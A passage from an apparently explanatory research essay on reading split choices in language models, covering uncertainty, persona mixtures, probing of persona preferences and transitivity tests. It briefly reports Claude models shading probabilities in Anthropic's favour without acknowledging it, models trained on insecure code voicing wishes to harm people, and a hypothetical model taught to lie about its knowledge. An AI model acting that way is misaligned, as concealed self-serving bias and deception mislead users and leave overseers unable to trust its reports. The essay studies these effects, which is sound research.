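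Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preferences of the Assistant character, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. The Assistant's traits may also have spread to other text the model writes, including the user's side of a conversation. More narrowly, training may have reduced the probability of any text that leads toward serious harm. None of these explanations requires the model to misjudge coins, so it might still answer "50%" if asked for the chance of heads.

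Stated probabilities can shift too. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was in OpenAI. The models did not acknowledge this influence in their answers or their written reasoning.

Similarly, a model might favor aid programme A for an unrelated reason, such as which organization runs it, and so also rate A as likely to save more lives. A researcher who asked for that probability might get 70% and attribute the 70–30 split to uncertainty about the facts, when the preference had produced both numbers.

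### How to separate uncertainty from preference

The simplest way to rule out uncertainty about facts is to state them in the prompt. If the prompt says that A saves 1,000 lives and B saves 600, a model that cares only about lives should choose A every time. If it still splits 70–30, uncertainty about the number of lives is no longer a good explanation. The researcher should also reverse the two figures. A model that had been choosing A as often as it thought A was likely to save more lives would then switch to B, while one whose weak preference for A had nothing to do with lives would still choose A about 70% of the time.

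This works less well when the researcher doesn't know which facts matter. A choice between a kayak and a horse could depend on whether there is a lake nearby or who will feed the horse, and no prompt can settle every question like this. Models may also fail to mention what is missing. When Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of their prompts, the small models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. Adding facts can also change the choice, since a stated difference of 400 lives may be larger than the model had assumed.

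A researcher can instead ask for the belief in a separate context, before mentioning any choice or payoff, so that the stakes don't influence the answer and the stated belief doesn't influence the choice. But if beliefs vary between runs, the probability from one run may not be the one behind the choice in another. Smolin and Wilder's branching method reduces this problem. The researcher saves a chain of reasoning about the facts, then continues one copy with a request for a probability and another with the choice. If most chains that favor A on the facts lead to choosing A, and most that favor B lead to choosing B, varying beliefs can explain much of the split.

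Another test is to vary the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. Suppose the prompt states how many people would die if the model chose wrongly. If wrongly choosing A would lead to 200 deaths and wrongly choosing B would lead to 100, the model should choose A only if it is more than 67% (200/300) confident that A is right. The table shows how often three kinds of model would choose A. All three would split 70–30 if either mistake led to 100 deaths.

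| Lives lost if A is wrong / if B is wrong | Confidence needed to choose A | Belief varies between runs | Noisy comparison of expected lives | Choices match a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 200 / 100 | 67% | 11% | 55% | 70% |
| 300 / 100 | 75% | 2% | 40% | 70% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 50% | 70% | Almost 100% | 70% |

*Share of runs in which the model chooses A*

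The varying belief here averages 55%, as in the earlier example, and the noisy comparison uses a fixed belief of 70%. Multiplying both stakes by ten distinguishes these two explanations, because it makes the difference in expected lives ten times as large without changing the confidence needed. The stakes don't affect the choices of a model that matches its belief. They also don't affect a weak preference for A that has nothing to do with lives, so this test works best together with the one that states the facts.

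The predictions rely on the model's beliefs staying the same when the stakes change. That assumption failed badly in the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested, so a researcher should ask the model for the probability again at each level of stakes.

A researcher can test for factual uncertainty by asking "Which programme saves more lives?" and "Which programme would you fund?" the same number of times, with the same format and settings. If the model splits 99–1 on the factual question but 70–30 on funding, uncertainty about which programme saves more lives can't explain much of the funding split. If it splits 70–30 on both, uncertainty is a more plausible explanation, but the same position bias, or a preference that affects factual answers, could also produce both results.

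Factual questions with known answers can show how much of the variation is unrelated to uncertainty. A model that splits 90–10 on whether 1,000 lives is more than 600 is making mistakes that probably affect its funding choices too. But a split on a harder factual question doesn't show that the model holds one uncertain belief, since the split could also come from a mixture of conflicting answers.

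## What would it mean for one model to be a mixture of personas?

In the mixture reading of the kayak example, a persona that always chooses the kayak answers in 70% of runs, and one that always chooses the horse answers in the other 30%. This suggests that each run has its own persona from the start. That can't be literally true if the runs share a prompt, because the network is in the same state in all of them until the program draws the first token. The theories behind the mixture reading help to work out what it must mean instead.

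### From role-play to persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing chatbots as playing characters. If a text begins with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, a base model will most likely continue it with what such an assistant would write. On this view, the character can have beliefs and preferences, but the network that produces it has none.

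Shanahan and colleagues consider the comparison with an actor misleading in one respect. An actor studies a part in advance, whereas a chatbot doesn't commit to one character. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new piece of text makes some of them more likely and others less. The researchers call this a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over simulated characters.

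They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start. A chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in hidden notes.

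Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, and they take no position on whether a network explicitly represents the characters. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model extends the idea to chatbots that have had further training. According to this theory, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each later training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so it increases the weight on versions that would have given the trained reply and reduces the weight on the others.

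An invented example shows how this could lead to a mixture. Suppose two versions of the Assistant are equally probable at first, one who loves water and one who loves animals. Developers train the model on a reply that the water lover would give with a probability of 70% and the animal lover with a probability of 30%. By Bayes' rule, the water lover's weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

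If the water lover always chooses the kayak and the animal lover always chooses the horse, the model will now split 70–30 on a question that never appeared in its training. But five such examples would raise the water lover's weight to 98.6%. Long training should therefore remove most mixtures, except where the competing personas would reply similarly to the training examples but answer the new question differently. The choice between a kayak and a horse could easily be one of these exceptions. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view is somewhat too strong.

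Their main evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. The theory explains both results by the kind of character that would produce the training text. A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful and that the bird names were a clearer case. The reader conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

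### What the theory leaves open

According to Marks and colleagues, training leaves a distribution over Assistants, so both the prompt and random sampling can affect which one appears. They don't claim that the Assistant is the same persona in every context, that a model always stays in character, or that it portrays the character perfectly.

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. But they think personas may not explain everything a model does, and that the theory may describe future models less well as developers train them for longer after the base stage.

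They describe several possibilities for what else might be involved. At one extreme, the network is an agent with its own goals and the Assistant is a mask it wears. At the other, the network has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. The bias toward "heads" in the coin-flip test is one reason they reject the view that a trained model merely predicts text, but they don't think there is enough evidence to tell which possibility is right.

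A router, a simple mechanism that selects a persona, falls between these extremes. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob whenever they come up, so that no persona lies. It would give the same answers about the Olympics either way.

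A 70–30 split is ambiguous in the same way. Under the persona selection model, it could equally come from two Assistants with firm, opposing preferences or from one Assistant who slightly prefers the kayak.

### Every run starts in the same state

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why a run can't contain its own hidden choice before the program draws a token. The same text gives the same logits, apart from small rounding differences, so two runs can differ only after the program has drawn different tokens. When a model answers the kayak question with one letter, the runs that end in "A" and the runs that end in "B" are identical until the program draws that letter.

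Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice, or of the reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. Suppose a model picks the horse and, when a researcher asks why, replies that it has always loved animals. By then the earlier answer is part of the text, and the model may be producing an explanation that fits it. The reply doesn't show that an animal-loving persona was present before the answer was sampled.

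To demonstrate the error, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He then asked which option they had chosen and compared their answers with those from versions in which the text did contain a choice.

| What the text contained before the question | Later answers |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, and "DONE" | Spread over the ten options |
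| A statement of which option was the secret choice | About 99.9% of the probability on that option |
| A choice that the model had made by sampling | Matched that choice in about 99% of continuations |

The models could therefore track a choice once it was in the text. In the first condition, there was no choice specific to that run to track.

This argument allows the network to make the same choice in every run. It might settle on option 7 whenever it processes the instruction, just as it might portray the same Assistant with the same tastes every time. The argument only rules out the network portraying a kayak lover in some runs and a horse lover in others before anything random has happened. A developer could create that difference by adding a randomly chosen persona to a hidden part of the prompt, but then the runs would no longer all have the same prompt.

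### Asking a model to think of a number

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for hidden choices without relying on their reports of what they had chosen. The prompt asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then gave a fixed acknowledgement that it had done so. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1. In separate runs they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 runs for each number.

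If a model has exactly one number in mind in each run and answers honestly, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. This holds whether the number is always 7 or varies from run to run. Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, because they almost always answered "no". The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
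| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

A total near 1 doesn't show that a model had a number in mind. A model without one would also get a total of 1 if it answered "yes" to each of the ten questions 10% of the time. GPT-4o's result seems to be such a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

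Totals far from 1 are more informative because they rule out even a mixture of honest characters who each have one number in mind. A researcher could apply the same check to personas by listing ten items and asking, in separate fresh contexts, whether each one is the model's favorite. If the persona in every run had exactly one favorite on the list and answered honestly, the "yes" rates would add up to 1.

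Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of games without a contradiction. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after about 41 questions on average and never finished a game without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the models not having stored an object, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the prompt named the object and gave the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and other properties. Many of the contradictions must have had another cause, so this game is weaker evidence than the number test.

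In a third task, the model had to imagine four numbers and follow instructions to copy, move and remove them. If the model does this correctly, the last number left always equals one it set aside earlier. Eleven models that answered without written reasoning succeeded in between 0% and 26% of attempts. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 96.7% of attempts, although o4-mini succeeded in only 36%. Writing the numbers down gave the models something definite to track, as in Shkolnikov's experiment.

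### What a mixture means for a one-letter answer

For a one-letter answer in a fresh context, one can still write the kayak's probability as a mixture:

P(A) = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Here w is the weight of one persona, and p₁ and p₂ are the two personas' probabilities of choosing the kayak. The program draws a letter, not a persona, so saying that 30% of the runs "had" the horse persona adds nothing to saying that 30% produced the horse.

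We can test for a mixture by asking the model several questions in one conversation. Suppose the model also chooses between a cabin by a lake and a cabin by a stable. The kayak persona always picks the lake, and the horse persona always picks the stable. The table compares this mixture with two independent weak preferences that each give a 70–30 split.

| Pair of answers | Mixture, same conversation | Weak preferences, same conversation | Either reading, separate fresh contexts |
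|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak and lake | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Kayak and stable | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Horse and lake | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Horse and stable | 30% | 9% | 9% |

In separate contexts, the answer to one question can't affect the answer to the other, so both readings predict the same pairs of answers. In one conversation, the mixture reading predicts that the two answers will always match. Applying the mixture reading to a one-letter answer therefore also predicts how the model would answer linked questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. Matching answers wouldn't prove the reading correct, since a single persona with weak preferences might also choose the lake because it goes well with the kayak it has just chosen.

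When the model writes an explanation before it chooses, a persona can take hold earlier. Suppose the kayak persona would open with "Paddling" 20% of the time and the horse persona 1% of the time. If the program draws "Paddling", the kayak persona's weight rises from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.20) / (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01) = 97.9%

The rest of the explanation and the final choice will then probably fit the kayak persona. An opening that both personas would write equally often, such as "Both", leaves the weights at 70% and 30%. A persona can control one run and not another only after the program has drawn text that favors it. A persona described in the prompt, however, influences every run from the first token.

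Later text can change the weights again, so a persona that appears in the first answer may not last until the tenth. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that some conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model's internal state away from the region associated with the Assistant.

### Different preferences, shared machinery

Personas with different preferences might still rely on the same internal mechanisms in the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tested this, in addition to fitting separate utilities to Gemma-3-27B's choices under different personas. In the main experiments, Gemma chose which of two tasks to complete, with the tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000. It made these choices as the default Assistant and as six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character and Aura, an AI that believes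 it has experiences.

The personas' utilities were only weakly related. The correlations ranged from −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona, to 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist. The evil persona's correlation with the Assistant was −0.146. Other personas may differ less, because the researchers selected these six to be diverse and used prompts that described what each one liked. The mathematician's prompt, for instance, described it as loving proofs and having no patience for creative writing.

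The researchers then looked for a common mechanism with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network that researchers fit to predict something. In this case it predicted a task's utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The vector x contains the network's activations as it processes the task, w contains the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The researchers fitted w and b using only the Assistant's utilities. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the Assistant's utilities.

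They then applied the same probe to the activations that Gemma produced under the other persona prompts. If the probe had measured only what the Assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have had a correlation of about −0.146 with that persona's utilities. The actual correlation was 0.243. This is weak but positive, which suggests that the network partly uses the same direction to represent "good" for both personas, with different tasks at the good end. They also trained probes on the other personas, and in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

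The direction also affected choices when the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Reversing the direction changed the average share of choices going to the first task from about 5% to about 95% across the six personas. The researchers could also get the evil persona to choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

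This sharing has limits. The same kind of steering didn't work on Qwen-3.5-122B. When Qwen was fine-tuned to be a sadist, instead of only prompted, a probe trained on the Assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and one trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. Probes were also biased toward the persona they were trained on. When a probe trained on one non-Assistant persona was used to predict the preferences of another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the first persona and only 0.43 with those of the second.

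In Gemma, the personas look more like different inputs to partly the same evaluation process than like separate decision mechanisms inside the network. The weights w stay the same, while the activations x change with the persona. A model with a shared mechanism can still be a mixture of personas if its preferences come in bundles, so that a run that favors the horse also favors the stable. The same mechanism can produce very different bundles, as the negative correlation between the Assistant and the evil persona shows.

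For the same reason, steering a 70–30 split doesn't reveal what caused it. If adding the direction raised the kayak's share to 95%, the direction could have strengthened a single persona's weak preference or changed the choices of a persona that would otherwise have taken the horse.

The researchers also looked for signs of one agent behind all the personas. If such an agent had its own preferences, probes trained on different personas might all be biased toward them. They found no clear shared bias, and the probes were not especially biased toward the Assistant's preferences. This is some evidence against a hidden agent, at least one whose preferences a linear probe could detect.

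None of this shows that Gemma switches between personas when the prompt doesn't name one. On a sample of 200 tasks, Gemma's utilities with "You are a helpful assistant" added to the prompt correlated at 0.975 with its utilities without it. The default preferences are therefore stable on average. They would be stable in this way whether Gemma had one Assistant persona or several that always appeared in the same proportions.

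### Does context change the persona or its preferences?

In ordinary use, prompts more often describe a task than a persona. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task affects the choices models make. They asked five models to make the same choices in isolation and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

In the comparisons of countries, changing the context changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 tests. On Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in the temperature test, rewording the question changed the choices significantly in only 3 of 30 tests.

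The models also compared 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The order was similar in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Some changes affect what a safety researcher would report. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

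Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of preferences that depend on context, rather than one fixed set. They argue that a question with no stated task is also a context. All five models ranked countries in the Global North higher without a task than on average across contexts.

A mixture of personas could explain these results. Suppose a model chooses the kayak 70% of the time when the question stands alone and 85% of the time in a Reddit post. The Reddit context may have raised the kayak persona's weight from 70% to 85% while both personas kept their firm preferences. Alternatively, a single persona making every choice could have come to like the kayak more, with its utility gap rising from 0.85 to 1.73. In the formula for P(A), the context could change w, p₁ or p₂, and we can't tell which from the new share alone. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open the possibility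 that the model's preferences stay the same but it infers that the user expects a different answer in a Reddit post.

Asking more questions would help distinguish a change in the personas' weights from a change in one persona's preferences. If the context only changes the weights of two firm personas, every question on which they disagree should move together from 70–30 to 85–15. A change in one persona's preferences could affect the choice about the kayak but not the one about the lakeside cabin. The prediction that the splits move together is much weaker with many personas, because their weights can change in many more ways.

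The rank correlation of 0.96 also means that if each context brings out different personas, they must mostly agree on the broad order of the outcomes, unlike the evil persona and the Assistant in the Gemma experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different options and different measures of correlation, but it suggests that ordinary tasks change a model's preferences far less than a prompt that describes a new character. When the changes are this small, calling the result a new persona adds information only if the same set of preferences also appears in other contexts.

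## Can consistent personas look inconsistent when their choices are pooled?

Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the horse in two thirds of runs, the horse over the bicycle in two thirds, and the bicycle over the kayak in two thirds. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options agrees with all of them. Three personas with firm, consistent rankings can produce exactly these figures if each appears in a third of runs. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the model has no coherent preferences, even though each persona does.

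| Persona's ranking | Kayak or horse | Horse or bicycle | Bicycle or kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak, horse, bicycle | Kayak | Horse | Kayak |
| Horse, bicycle, kayak | Horse | Horse | Bicycle |
| Bicycle, kayak, horse | Kayak | Bicycle | Bicycle |
| All runs pooled | Kayak 67% | Horse 67% | Bicycle 67% |

Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that one person's choices can form such a cycle too. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places, and she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any one day, but over the term her choices form a cycle in which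 she picks each place over the next 67% of the time.

If every persona follows its ranking without error, a cycle requires at least three personas. With two, the more frequent persona determines every majority, so the 70–30 mixture of a kayak persona and a horse persona could not produce a cycle. Two personas can produce one if their choices are noisy. The table applies an example from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) to the same three options.

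| | Kayak over horse | Horse over bicycle | Kayak over bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First persona | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Second persona | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Equal mixture | 55% | 75% | 45% |

The first persona mostly ranks the kayak above the horse and the horse above the bicycle. The second mostly ranks the horse first and the kayak last. In the mixture, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the bicycle, and the bicycle beats the kayak.

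### How strong a pooled cycle can be

McFadden and Richter's condition limits how strong such a cycle can be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices, so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In Condorcet's case, each probability is two thirds, so they add up to exactly 2.

If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings with fixed shares can explain its choices. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so the three rates in a mixture can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. At least 10% of the answers would have to come from something that follows the cycle itself. Adding coin flips doesn't help, because their rates add up to only 1.5. The closest a mixture can come is Condorcet's 67–33 split on each pair.

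Distinguishing a total of 2 from 2.1 takes a lot of data. If a researcher asks about each pair ten times and gets 7–3 all the way around the cycle, the result is close to what Condorcet's three personas would give. The researcher would need about 400 runs for each pair to have an 80% chance of showing that a true 70–30 cycle exceeds the limit.

The limit also assumes that each persona's share is the same for every pair of options. If mentioning a horse makes an animal-loving persona more likely, the shares differ between questions, and a mixture can produce a cycle of any strength. A total above 2 therefore rules out only mixtures of personas whose shares stay fixed.

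### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Cycles are the most obvious way for choices to conflict with a single ranking, but choices can also conflict with a particular model of noise without forming a cycle. Economists and psychologists use three rules to test for this. Suppose the kayak gets at least half the choices against the horse, and the horse gets at least half against the bicycle. Each rule sets a minimum for the kayak's share against the bicycle. In the definitions that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives:

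- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires more than the lower of the other two shares, unless all three are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the higher of the other two shares.

The table compares these rules with the limit on mixtures, which requires the kayak's share to be at least the sum of the other two shares minus 100%.

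| Lowest share allowed for the kayak against the bicycle | If the other two shares are 70% and 70% | If they are 90% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate | 70% | Just over 70% |
| Strong | 70% | 90% |
| Any mixture of rankings | 40% | 60% |

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the strong rule implies the moderate rule, which implies the weak one. The mixture limit has no fixed place in this order. It is looser than the weak rule when the shares are 70% and 70%, but stricter when they are 90% and 70%.

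The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong rule because its choice probabilities depend only on the utility gap and rise with it. The gap between the kayak and the bicycle is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The same argument holds for a Thurstonian model in which every option has the same variance. It also holds when coin flips replace a fixed share of answers, since the probability still rises with the gap.

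A Thurstonian model with unequal variances guarantees only the moderate rule. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reports a result by He and Natenzon that choices obey the moderate rule exactly when their probabilities have the form

P(A) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

where F is an increasing curve and d is a measure of distance between the options. With normally distributed utilities, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two. A pair with noisier options has a larger d, which pulls its split toward 50–50.

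A mixture of rankings can break all three rules if the rankings are unrestricted, since Condorcet's case breaks even the weak one. A violation of the strong rule could therefore come from a mixture of personas, unequal noise, or another cause.

### People who seemed to have cyclic preferences

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky asked eight students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, where larger prizes had lower chances of winning. He had picked the students from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. Each student saw every pair 20 times, and Tversky took cycles in their majority choices as evidence of intransitive preferences.

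Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the mixture limit. Six of the eight students exceeded it, but only one by a statistically significant amount. In a new experiment with 18 unselected people and three sets of gambles, they found two significant violations in 54 sets of choices, both by the same person. Most of the apparent inconsistency could therefore have come from people switching between consistent rankings.

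The mixture might have passed this test just because it is flexible, so the researchers simulated 1,000 choosers that broke the limit. The test detected 76.6% of them, and none produced data that fit a mixture perfectly. In contrast, 23 of the 54 sets of data from real participants fit perfectly. This is good evidence that people's choices were more structured than arbitrary inconsistency would produce, but it doesn't show that anyone switched rankings.

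### Do language models stay within the mixture limit?

An early test on language models found few violations. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets of gambles to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They varied the format of the probabilities and prizes, which produced 300 sets of choices. They found substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings in ten of the 300 and against the weak rule in one. All the violations came from chat or instruction-tuned versions.

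But a model can pass these tests even if the content of the gambles doesn't affect its choices. The researchers pooled both orders of each pair, so a model that always chose the first gamble would split 50–50 on every pair and satisfy both conditions. Kireyev's hotel experiment found strong habits of this kind in several small Llama models.

Wasson and colleagues asked five newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two acts was morally worse, for example cheating in a marathon or throwing a cat across a room. The acts came in six groups of seven, which gave 21 pairs per group. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers took the choice probabilities from the first token. They kept the two orders of the options separate, which gave 60 sets of probabilities.

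With more than five options, checking every group of three isn't enough to show that a mixture fits. The researchers therefore listed all 5,040 possible rankings of seven acts and used linear programming to check whether any weighted combination of them matched the probabilities. One did for only 13 of the 60 sets, while the weak rule held in 36.

These failures don't mean that most sets contained cycles. GPT-5.2 failed the mixture test in some sets where it favored one ranking by at least 90–10 on every pair. For example, if the kayak beats the horse 99–1 and the horse beats the bicycle 99–1, a mixture requires the kayak to beat the bicycle at least 98–2. A 90–10 split between the kayak and the bicycle would fail, even though all three choices clearly fit one ranking. The test gives only pass or fail, so a tiny discrepancy counts the same as a strong cycle.

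Position bias could also explain some of the failures. Suppose a model prefers the bicycle to the horse and the horse to the kayak, each by 2 in log-odds, and adds 4 to whichever option comes first. If the kayak comes first in both of its pairs and the horse comes before the bicycle, the kayak beats the horse 88–12, the horse beats the bicycle 88–12, and the kayak and bicycle tie. The shares for kayak over horse, horse over bicycle and bicycle over kayak add up to 2.26, although the model has only one ranking. In the moral experiment, reversing the order changed the ranking, or which groups of three acts broke the weak rule, in 26 of 30 cases.

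When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models satisfied both the weak rule and the mixture limit. Gemini did so even though none of its 12 sets fit a mixture on its own. Averaging can produce a fit that the individual sets lack, but if every set fits a mixture, their average must too, because a mixture of mixtures is also a mixture. Pooling different questions, wordings or orders therefore makes it easier for the data to fit a mixture.

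### A test for one ordering in seven models

Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orderings describe a model's choices better than one. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four tasks, each with 50 items:

- choosing the funnier joke
- choosing which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, based on the *Moral Machine* experiment, which asked people the same kind of question
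- choosing the US city with the larger population
- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

Each task has 1,225 possible pairs. The models saw every pair several times in both orders and under all four wordings.

The researchers first tested whether a single score for each item could explain the choices. For every group of three items, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

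shortfall = max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C)

Negative values count as zero. If A beats B 70–30, B beats C 80–20 and A beats C only 60–40, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

Some shortfall will occur by chance. To estimate how much, they calculated each item's average share of wins against all the others, then fitted a curve that predicts a pair's split from the difference between the two averages. The curve had to rise but could otherwise have any shape, so the test didn't depend on the exact form of the Bradley–Terry model. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average shortfall in those sets with the shortfall in the real answers.

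In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger. This remained true when the researchers analyzed each wording and each order separately, so pooling prompts can't explain the whole result. The size of the excess varied greatly, with a median across the separate conditions of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess that small can be statistically significant in a large dataset but make no practical difference.

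### One ranking can fail the same test

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of utilities, however noisy, can explain these results. They reason that all random-utility models, including Thurstonian ones, obey the strong rule. This is true if every option is equally noisy, but a Thurstonian model can give each option its own variance, as the one used by Mazeika and colleagues does.

Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 2, the horse 1 and the bicycle 0. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the kayak and the horse but 5 for the bicycle, perhaps because the model sometimes treats it as a racing bike and sometimes as a rusty wreck.

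| Pair | Calculation | Share for the option with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²)) | Almost exactly 100% |
| Horse over bicycle | Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 5²)) | 58% |
| Kayak over bicycle | Φ(2 / √(0.1² + 5²)) | 66% |

The strong rule requires the kayak to beat the bicycle almost every time, and the observed rate falls 34 points short. Yet the majority choices all fit the same ranking of average utilities. The result is therefore evidence against a single set of utilities with equal noise, but it doesn't rule out a single set with unequal noise.

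The same choices can also be described as a distribution over rankings, because every random-utility model is equivalent to one. The kayak always ranks above the horse, while the bicycle ranks last in 58% of runs, between the other two in 8% and first in 34%. Calling these three rankings personas would be misleading, since only the bicycle's position changes. The persona reading is more plausible when many options change places together, as they would if a persona that loves water replaced one that loves animals.

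A clear cycle would be harder to explain by unequal noise. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher average utility always gets more than half the choices, so the true probabilities can't form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B's answers. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, 50 items contain 19,600 groups of three, and one striking group doesn't show how common such cycles are. The average shortfall doesn't either, because it combines cycles with cases like the bicycle.

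### How many orderings did the mixture model find?

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and share of coin flips:

P(A) = Σ w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(gap(k))]

Here w(k) is the weight of ordering k, and the expression in square brackets is their earlier coin-flip formula applied to that ordering. The fitting procedure favors using few orderings unless the data support more.

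They summarize each fit by an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ w(k) × ln w(k)), where w(k) is the weight on ordering k. This equals 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two split it equally. Weights of 70% and 30% give 1.84.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
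| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

*\* The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.*

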